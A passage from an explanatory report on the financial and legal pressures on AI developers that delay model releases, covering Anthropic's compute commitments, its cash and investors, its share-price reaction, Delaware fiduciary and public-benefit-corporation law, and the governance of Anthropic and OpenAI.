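A 14-day wait should lose Anthropic almost no sales, since its recent models were used internally for months before general release. But it would slow research each time a new model is finished. Anthropic finished three between July and October, so a 14-day rule would have set its research back about eight days in total in the 25% case. The setback also grows as models become more useful for research, which is when Amodei thinks waiting matters most.

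Outsiders can't easily check that Anthropic keeps its rule. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work counts as safety research and which as capabilities research. The two overlap, since a tool that finds errors in training code, for example, makes the next model both safer and better. Anthropic also decides when training has ended, so it could start the rule's time period earlier by calling further adjustments something other than training. Evaluators inside the company might notice this if they can see what staff use the model for.

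Making researchers wait 60 to 90 days before using a model to build its successor would also change developers' incentive to delay release. Some recent models were in internal use for only a little longer than that before general release, so customers could get a model at about the same time as those researchers. AI Futures Notes goes further for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, proposing that developers release them before using them for that research. But developers now benefit from holding a model back because they can use it for internal research. Without that benefit, a delay would lose them just as many sales and bring much less in return, so they would have a stronger reason to release early.

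## Compute contracts, cash and investors

A developer that delays a model still has to pay for the computers it ordered to train and run that model. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company starts paying when the supplier makes the computers available, whether or not a new model is ready to run on them. The money has to come from customers, savings or investors.

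Developers are partly guessing when they decide how much computing power to order. In December 2025, when Anthropic was running short of it, Amodei described the company's future needs as a "cone of uncertainty", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. A developer that orders too little has to turn customers away or rent more computers at short notice, usually at a higher price, while one that orders too much pays for machines it can't fully use. A late model can leave a developer with too much computing power, because it ordered enough for the customers it expected the model to attract.

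### What Anthropic has agreed to pay

Anthropic described its largest deals in its October prospectus. Several are for TPUs, AI chips that Google designs with the chipmaker Broadcom. The amounts and exit terms below come from Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | No, except on default |
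| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
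| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only for missed targets or a serious breach |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda misses deadlines |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

None of these exit terms covers a delayed model release. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The SpaceX deal is the main one Anthropic can end, and SpaceX can end it on the same notice.

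News reports have put Anthropic's total commitments at anywhere from $417 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because they count different contracts. The easiest figure to reproduce is the $518 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus seen in September. It is the sum of six deals, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX's xAI and AMD, at their size in that draft. Without xAI and AMD, the total falls to about $414 billion, or 80% of $518 billion, which is the share Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

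The $417 billion figure is close to this, either by coincidence or because it covers many of the same contracts. It comes from a *Fortune* report cited in UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* and covers agreements that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years. It excludes the $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031. UA.News dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchases were only about $55 billion at that date, excluding leases. Anthropic therefore probably signed most of the agreements during 2026.

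The New Republic cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $475 billion for computing agreements over the next decade, most of them non-cancelable. The SpaceX, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda deals in the table total about $476 billion, so the *Journal* may have left out the Broadcom leases, the AMD hardware and the later TPU capacity, though other combinations of deals come almost as close to its figure.

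The whole table adds up to $782–807 billion. MarketWatch also arrived at "up to $807 billion", but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns against treating this as a fixed debt. The total includes the full price of the SpaceX deal, for example, although Anthropic could cancel most of it.

Anthropic first gave its own total in November. By November 10, it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This is larger than the earlier sums partly because it runs to 2045 and includes deals that Anthropic had not described individually. For a developer deciding whether to delay a release, the payment dates matter more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September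 2027. It owes more than $450 billion by 2030, including that $70.7 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

### Other developers' bills

OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though CNBC reported three months later that the company had given investors a lower target of about $600 billion by 2030. According to Reuters, OpenAI expects to share the costs of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

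By reported figures, OpenAI and Anthropic each lost more than $1.50 for every dollar of revenue in 2025. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to accounts that the newsletter capefearadvisors treats as reported rather than filed (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*). It reportedly used only about $8 billion in cash, since an operating loss can include non-cash costs such as shares given to staff. Anthropic lost about $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

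Anthropic's position then improved quickly. In the first nine months of 2026, it had an operating loss of $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and its operations generated $6.6 billion in net cash, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investment site. The company also reported a net loss of $104 billion, but about $94 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors could exchange for shares rose in value along with the company. A release delay wouldn't increase that charge and might reduce it.

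Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits. Alphabet made about $132 billion in 2025 and Meta about $60 billion. But even Google has to keep outside investors interested. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

### What six weeks costs

Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month for SpaceX's computers once all of them are delivered, which it expects in December 2026. Six weeks at that rate would cost about $4.3 billion, or roughly 3% of the $131 billion that, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had on hand before its listing.

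The listing then raised about $79.4 billion for Anthropic, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* reports that suppliers and other business partners bought another $26 billion of shares privately. If Anthropic's other cash stayed about the same, it now has roughly $236 billion.

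| Six weeks of | Cost | Share of $131 billion | Share of $236 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX capacity at full delivery | $4.3 billion | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| All computing, at the third-quarter rate | $4.5 billion | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Payments already committed for the year to September 2027 | $8.2 billion | 6.2% | 3.5% |

A training delay wastes little of this money, because Anthropic can use the computers for smaller experiments, for further reinforcement learning on existing models, or to serve customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $5.50 for every dollar it spent on running Claude for customers, after deducting marketing costs and fees to partners that resell Claude. At that rate, using less than a fifth of the SpaceX capacity for paying customers would cover the whole bill. New customers may be less profitable than existing ones, but Anthropic has been short of computing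 power, so it would probably find customers for the extra capacity.

Anthropic can't move every machine from training to serving paying customers overnight. Companies may connect and configure a cluster for one large training run, and some of the computers could sit idle while engineers reconfigure them. Still, losing a quarter of the SpaceX capacity for six weeks would cost about $1.1 billion, less than 1% of the cash Anthropic held before listing.

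A release delay also wastes computing power, because newer models are often cheaper to run. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it said the model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency. Customers kept on an older model may use more computers for the same work, which leaves Anthropic less capacity to sell to others if it is short of computers.

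### What changes over a year

A year of the SpaceX capacity would cost Anthropic about $37 billion. Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice and pay only about $9.3 billion. But SpaceX could then give the computers to its own subsidiary, xAI, or sell them to another rival, which would help a competitor catch up.

Anthropic's other bills also rise. Its commitments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Its annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to Head Topics. To meet those payments from sales, Anthropic has to increase its revenue a great deal, and it presumably expects most of the growth to come from new models.

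Anthropic's savings could still cover a long delay. If revenue stayed at $81 billion a year, Anthropic bought no computing beyond its commitments, and its other costs stayed at the third-quarter rate of about $31 billion a year, its $236 billion would last about four years. It would use about $21 billion of that in the first year and $67 billion a year afterward. If revenue immediately fell by half, the money would last about two and a half years. This crude calculation leaves out interest on the Broadcom leases and treats some costs that Anthropic pays in shares as cash, but the errors would have to be very large for cash to run out within a year.

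Anthropic's lenders would react much sooner. Under a March 2026 deal, Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion for lease payments through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, it rises to 13% and the notes can convert into shares at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. The discount would let the lender exchange the notes for shares worth about $49 billion, at the expense of other shareholders.

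A default would be much more serious. CNA's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* explains that some missed payments could make a large part of Anthropic's lease obligations due at once and limit its use of the Broadcom loan to pay them. Anthropic is far from defaulting, but the clause gives its finance staff a good reason to object to any plan that would leave revenue uncertain for a long time.

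### How investors apply pressure

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so other shareholders have few direct ways to make the company release a model. Investors have more influence over money they haven't yet provided.

Investors can pay in stages. In April, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, with $20 billion tied to milestones, and Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion, with $30 billion tied to performance targets, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Deep Feed (2026). If those targets depend on sales, a delayed release could postpone the next payment. Even without contractual targets, a developer that will soon need to raise money has a reason not to disappoint investors.

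Some investors have mixed interests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* describes how Amazon and Google supply Anthropic with computers, resell Claude and offer competing models. They might welcome a delay that helped their own models, but they also profit when Anthropic's sales grow. Broadcom has a clearer interest in Anthropic's growth, which makes Anthropic less likely to stop paying for certain equipment. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if that happens, and could owe them as much as $43 billion.

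Some investors have also tried to get Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, according to reporting by *The Information* cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible and that few others in the industry could speak as openly. The critics didn't stop Amodei from later publishing two long essays calling for slower progress, but they may have affected his tone or the timing of his announcements, which would be harder to see.

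A planned listing adds to the pressure because a company has to persuade thousands of new investors within a few weeks. Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus. But the prospectus disclosed a training delay, and investors still asked for several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78.

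OpenAI put off its own listing, which Altman said was to address safety concerns, according to Business Today. His explanation is plausible, because a private company can pause training without having to publish the effect on its sales three months later. But it also makes OpenAI look good, and volatile markets, rising borrowing costs or investors' worries about an AI bubble could each have persuaded the company to wait. Until it lists, OpenAI has to raise money from private investors, who can ask for conditions.

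Once a company is listed, quarterly results make small delays easier to notice. In the example of a three-month release delay, Anthropic would lose $1.3 billion in sales if 10% of the affected spending moved to rivals. That is tiny compared with its cash, but its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German article for investors. The lost sales would have roughly tripled that loss, and a headline saying so could worry shareholders more than the amount justified.

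When its share price falls, a company has to issue more shares to raise the same amount, though the fall doesn't reduce its existing cash. Raising $50 billion takes about 470 million shares at $106 each and 625 million at $80. A lower price also makes staff poorer if much of their pay is in shares, which gives them a personal reason to dislike an expensive delay. Anthropic's existing shareholders couldn't sell freely straight after the listing, but up to 303 million more shares, worth about $32 billion at the 30 November price, become tradable on 15 December.

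Index funds will hardly react to a delay. They buy a company's shares because it is in the index, and they can't sell merely because they dislike a decision about training. The research firm Intropic expected these funds to want about 28% of the shares in Anthropic's offering. The share price therefore depends heavily on a smaller group of investors who trade on the news.

### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

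Anthropic faced its first test as a listed company 11 days after the listing, when Amodei announced the postponed training run. Nolan's 7% figure is from early trading. The shares had closed at $91.88 the previous Friday and opened about 5% higher at $96.62, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up*. They finished the day at $106.45, up 15.9% from Friday's close, adding about $190 billion to the company's market value.

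It is tempting to conclude that investors liked the delay. Economists would check this with an event study, which compares the actual return on a share with the return they would have expected without the news:

Abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b measures how strongly the share normally follows the market, and a is its average return when the market doesn't move. Suppose AI shares rose 3% that day, a is zero and b is 1.5. Anthropic's shares should then have risen 4.5% anyway, leaving an abnormal return of 11.4%. These inputs are invented. Nobody could have estimated the real ones well, because researchers usually use months of earlier trading to find a and b, and Anthropic had been on the market for only six trading days.

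They would also need to know how much the price moves on a day without important news. A return of 11.4% would be extraordinary for a share that normally moves 1% a day, but it could easily be chance for one that often moves 8%. Anthropic's shares had fallen as low as $73.85 on 25 November and then risen 24% by that Friday's close, before Amodei published anything about the delay.

Even a reliable abnormal return would include the effect of everything else that investors learned or expected about Anthropic that day:

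- Index funds had to buy because of the MSCI change, and other traders could buy first in the hope of selling to them.
- Investors were expecting news from Anthropic about encryption. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* cites a Reuters report that it concerned methods meant to withstand quantum computers.
- There was speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations, and one analyst thought revenue was approaching $90 billion a year.
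- Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow other developers. Investors might like those laws because they would protect Anthropic's lead, while disliking its own delay.

If index funds caused the rise by buying a lot at once, part of it should disappear over the following days, whereas the price should stay higher if investors had learned that the company was worth more. The shares fell by about 2 or 3% on 1 December, depending on the exchange, which fits either explanation. More shares become tradable on 15 December, which will make any longer comparison harder.

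If this was the delay in the prospectus, it was also partly known already, and investors could have taken it into account when they bought the shares at $83. The price on 30 November could respond only to what was new, such as the January date, the possibility of a longer wait and the pause in some releases.

Rivals' share prices wouldn't settle the question either. Alphabet's shares might have risen because investors expected the delay to help Google, or because Alphabet owned around 13% of Anthropic, a stake that gained about $25 billion in value during the day.

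Investors probably didn't expect the delay to destroy a large part of Anthropic's value. If they had thought it would destroy a fifth, the other news would have had to raise the price by about 45% to leave it 16% higher. They could still have expected a loss of a few per cent, and one day's trading is almost no guide to how they would react if Anthropic kept a finished model from customers for six months.

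### Safe Superintelligence

One company has avoided much of this pressure by not selling anything. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. They planned to release no product before a safe superintelligence, and argued that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

Investors gave SSI $1 billion within three months of its founding and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, though it had no product or revenue. They were presumably betting on Sutskever's reputation and on an enormous eventual profit. SSI's funding therefore disproves the strongest version of the argument about investors, that nobody will fund an AI company unless it keeps releasing models.

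SSI is much weaker evidence that a company can stay at the frontier this way. The $3 billion it had raised by the end of 2025 would pay for about a month of Anthropic's SpaceX capacity. Sutskever responded to this kind of comparison in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that larger companies spend much of their computing on customers and divide the rest among many projects, so the gap in research is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's accounts only partly support this, because most of its computing did not go to customers. It spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about twice what SSI had raised by the end of 2025.

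The leading public models of 2026 came from companies that sell access to them, and there is no public evidence that SSI has matched those models. It could have made great progress in private, since a company with no customers has little need to publicize its results. But Sutskever had become less certain about waiting, for reasons that had little to do with investors. He told Patel that SSI might release something earlier, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

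### Whether only profit-maximisers can keep up

A common, broader financial argument against waiting is that training a frontier model costs tens of billions of dollars, investors fund whichever company promises the highest return, and a company that gives up profit for safety eventually can't afford the next model. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that Anthropic "cannot afford to fall too far behind" while it takes a more cautious approach.

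A frontier developer does need an enormous amount of money, and SSI's case shows how little $3 billion buys. But a developer doesn't need every dollar it could get. Anthropic cut off customers who had brought in 5–7% of its revenue, held back Mythos and postponed a training run, and it still completed the largest share offering on record.

The argument also rests on a confusion between profit now and profit later. OpenAI stayed at the frontier in 2025 while losing more than it earned, because investors expected a large return eventually. They might accept a delay for the same reason. A model that causes a disaster could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and a government ban, so even an investor who cares only about money might prefer to wait six weeks. But if investors are sure that waiting will never be profitable, a company's reputation for caution won't keep them interested for long.

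Anthropic's record doesn't show how large a sacrifice investors would tolerate. Its sales grew more than sevenfold between 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, so investors could ignore a sacrifice that might have alarmed them at a company that wasn't growing. Buyers of its shares were also expecting much more growth. At the end of November, 12 of the 13 analysts that MarketBeat follows recommended buying the shares, with an average target of about $156, nearly 50% above that day's close. A developer with $236 billion can pay its bills through a year's delay, but it would have to tell these investors that much of the growth they paid for will come later, or perhaps not at all.

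## What directors owe shareholders

Under American company law, directors can delay a model that could be profitable for months with little risk of losing a shareholder lawsuit, provided they study the danger, have no personal stake in the decision and think that waiting will help the company.

Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta all incorporated there, and American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to disputes between its directors and shareholders, even when the company operates in California.

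### The business judgment rule

Directors manage other people's money, so they owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and for the company's benefit rather than their own.

Judges rarely assess whether directors made a wise decision. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless shareholders who sue present facts that contradict one of those assumptions, the court upholds any decision with a rational business purpose. Courts defer because judges know less about a business than its directors do, and because directors who had to pay for every unlucky decision would take too few risks.

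Directors can lose this protection through carelessness, but only if it is serious. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar company, grossly negligent for approving its sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. Delaware then let companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have one, but it doesn't cover disloyalty or bad faith.

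People who think directors must maximise profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, a Michigan case from 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company had plenty of cash, because he wanted to build more factories and sell cheaper cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The court said that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop Ford from building the factories, saying that judges are not business experts. Delaying a model's release is much more like deciding when to build a factory than like withholding spare cash.

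The other case, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), comes from Delaware itself. The two men who controlled the classified advertising site Craigslist cared little about making money from it. When eBay, which owned 28%, launched a competing site, the two men adopted measures to dilute its stake and limit its ability to sell its shares, partly to protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. The judge struck down most of these measures. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form have to promote the company's value for its shareholders. But he didn't order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and eBay hadn't asked him to.

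A Meta shareholder argued in a lawsuit that the company's directors should consider how its conduct hurt the rest of the economy, since most investors also own shares in other companies. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. Meta's directors therefore need a reason connected to Meta if they delay a model.

Directors can usually justify a delay as serving shareholders' interests, since an accident could cost the company far more. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Directors also don't have to show that the delay pays off this quarter. In a 1989 case over Time's merger with Warner, the Delaware Supreme Court let directors keep to a long-term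 plan even though shareholders could have made more money immediately from a rival offer. The main exception is a sale of control of the company, when directors usually have to seek the best price available.

### A lawsuit over a six-month delay

Suppose the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation learn in January that their company's finished model can break into well-defended networks. They spend a day with the safety staff, read an outside evaluator's report, hear that delaying the model's release by six months will reduce profit by about $5 billion, and vote to delay it. By July a rival has taken a tenth of the company's customers, the share price has fallen by a fifth, and a shareholder sues.

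The company suffered the loss, so the shareholder has to bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. According to Open Casebook, Delaware sets no minimum holding for such a suit in an ordinary corporation, so one share is enough if the shareholder already owned it at the time of the decision. But the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that at least half of the directors couldn't judge that request impartially. Voting for the delay doesn't by itself make a director partial, so the case could well end at this stage.

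If the suit continues, the shareholder could claim that the directors were careless. The day of meetings and the evaluator's report are good evidence against that claim, and a charter clause would probably protect them from damages anyway. A chief executive who had imposed the delay alone, with no record of the reasons, would face a greater risk of liability. Executives owe the same duties, and Delaware doesn't let a charter protect them from damages for carelessness in a derivative suit.

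A shareholder who alleges disloyalty must show a conflict of interest. If most of the directors owned large stakes in a rival, the court would drop the presumption in their favour and make them prove that delaying the release was fair to the company. One such director out of seven would usually not be enough, especially if that director left the room for the vote.

The shareholder might do better with a claim of bad faith. The *eBay* decision would help the shareholder if the directors wrote that the delay would never benefit the company and that they didn't care. It would help very little if they wrote that an attack using the model could ruin the company, even if their true motives were mixed. The shareholder could also claim that the delay wasted company property, but would have to show that no reasonable person could have approved it.

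The shareholder might also ask the court to order the model's release. The judge would then have to decide whether the model was safe enough to sell, the sort of business question the rule keeps out of court. The directors would very probably win on all of these claims. But the case could still take up months of their time and force them to hand over embarrassing emails, so a board that fears lawsuits might shorten a delay it could have defended.

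Directors also face a legal risk if they release a model too early. They have to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main dangers. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders sued, claiming that the board had no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the main claim proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. Such suits are hard to win, but ignoring repeated warnings about a dangerous model might expose directors to more legal risk than delaying its release by six months.

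### What changes in a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. Delaware introduced this form of for-profit company in 2013. Under section 362 of the state's corporation law, such a company names at least one public benefit in its charter. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Section 365 requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

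The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter gives none of the three a fixed weight. It treats directors as having met their duties if their decision on how to balance them was informed and disinterested and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

In the example, the claims of carelessness and waste would change little, because this test is so close to the ordinary rule. Under section 365, the directors' ownership of stock wouldn't by itself create a conflict of interest. The claim of bad faith would become much weaker, because the directors could openly admit that they expected the delay to cost shareholders money and had approved it to protect hospitals from hackers. They would still have to consider the shareholders' losses, so an email dismissing those losses as irrelevant would be unwise. Courts have decided very few cases about the duty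 to balance, so there is some doubt about how a judge would treat a delay of several years.

Section 367 limits who can sue over the balance. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's listing price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that value, shareholders would have needed about $22 billion of stock to sue if the company were unlisted. Listing cut the requirement to $2 million, which several small investors can meet by pooling their shares.

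Shareholders would gain little from a derivative suit. Even if the directors somehow repaid the whole $5 billion, the money would go to the company, and an investor with $2 million of stock in a $1.1 trillion company would be about $9,000 better off. Lawyers are often keener on these suits than shareholders are, because a court can award the lawyers fees out of a settlement.

The public can't use the statute to force a delay, because under Section 365 directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. The wording that protects a cautious board would also protect Anthropic's directors if they released a dangerous model after an informed discussion. A hospital harmed by the model couldn't sue the directors for giving too little weight to humanity's interests, though it might have another claim, such as negligence.

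### Who can remove directors who delay

Shareholders who can't win in court can normally vote for new directors, who can then replace the chief executive. A campaign at an annual meeting can change a company's plans faster than a lawsuit can. But at each of these four developers, one person or a small group controls who sits on the board.

| Company | Legal form | Who controls the board |
|---|---|---|
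| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' special share controls the vote for the other three |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors and can remove them |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes in 2025 |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of the votes in 2025 |

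Mark Zuckerberg and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each, so they control their companies while owning a small part of them. Although Meta's charter includes no public benefit, the company can hold back a model without risking defeat in a shareholder vote as long as Zuckerberg agrees. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, needs Page and Brin to tolerate a delay.

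A founder with this much power can also ignore shareholders who want more caution. For years, Meta resisted investors who raised concerns about children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides control among several groups. The trust holds the only share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board but gives it no part of the profits. The seven co-founders hold the only Class F share through Founder LLC. This share gives them their 50.1% of the vote, which Anthropic can't dilute by issuing more shares.

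Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't form a majority, the share follows the votes of the public's Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public investors could then decide who fills three seats, but the trust would still control the other four. A hedge fund that objected to a training delay could therefore buy shares for years and still be unable to replace the board.

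The trustees could change the leadership more easily. They can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, but they can choose directors who will, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust was designed so that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they wouldn't lose money if it lost a quarter's sales. In October 2026 the trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body, which leaves some doubt about whether they would recognise a technical danger that management had missed.

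The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. One of its four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties. During those months, he and the other shareholder-elected directors could have prevailed over the trust's directors on whether to release a model, unless he had a conflict of interest.

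Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters and no right to profits. They matter because, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the trust's directors insisted on a delay that the founders opposed, the result might depend on how employees voted, and outside investors would have no say.

The founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the Class F and Class E shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Shareholders could replace only about a third of the board each year, and the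 trust would presumably still choose the majority.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, finished reorganising in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the operating company's stock and the power to appoint and remove that company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, had investigated the change and agreed, on certain conditions, not to oppose it.

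One condition goes further than the ordinary duty to balance interests. On safety and security, the operating company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. If a shareholder sued over a six-month safety delay, the directors could reply that they weren't allowed to consider the lost profit. But they would first have to show that the delay was about safety, which would be easier for a model with dangerous hacking abilities than for one that only annoyed users.

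The foundation also controls a safety and security committee that can stop a release, even if OpenAI's own rules would permit it. The committee's chair may attend the operating company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance. Unlike the public, these officials can sue to protect a charity's purpose, so OpenAI's directors have at least one opponent who might sue over a premature release.

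The two boards had almost the same members when the new structure began. People who approve a release as directors of the company may not judge it very differently as directors of the foundation.

### Whether the structures hold under pressure

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board's legal power to dismiss him was undisputed, but the directors couldn't run the company without its employees and investors.

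Critics expect something similar at Anthropic. An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A 2026 Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, compares the company's stated purpose to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", which the columnist thinks gave way to commercial interests. He also finds it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided the founders had stopped caring about safety.

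Part of the earlier criticism is now out of date, because public investors can't overrule the trust on their own. Loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and removing the trust's special share required its consent. Any exception would have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff can bypass the trust, so it offers the least protection when everyone inside the company wants to release a model and only the trustees object.

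A company can also change its legal form. A Delaware public benefit corporation can drop its public purpose if the board proposes it and a majority of the voting shares agree, unless its charter requires more. At Anthropic, this would normally need the founders' votes and the approval of the board, where the trust chooses most directors. The change was easier for xAI, which gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024. The public learned of this only the following year.

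Defenders of Anthropic's structure can reply that it was built mainly to resist outside investors and does that well. They can also argue that a trust that never dismisses anyone may still influence a chief executive who knows it could. This is possible, but hard to check from outside.

The structures seem much better at protecting leaders who want to wait than at restraining leaders who want to hurry. Amodei can postpone a training run without fearing a shareholder revolt. To stop him if he wanted to hurry, the trustees would have to notice the problem, fill their board seats, and be willing to oppose the founders and perhaps much of the staff.

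### What a listed company has to tell investors

American law requires a listed company to publish its results every quarter and report certain major events within days, but it doesn't require the company to announce every important decision immediately. The company can't tell a few favoured investors about a delayed model release before it tells everyone else, and its statements must not mislead investors about anything that would matter to them.

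A prospectus carries especially high legal risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue over an important false statement or misleading omission in the prospectus without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, so a fall to $70 could expose it to claims of up to $12.7 billion. It would pay less if it could show that something other than the false statement caused some or all of the fall.

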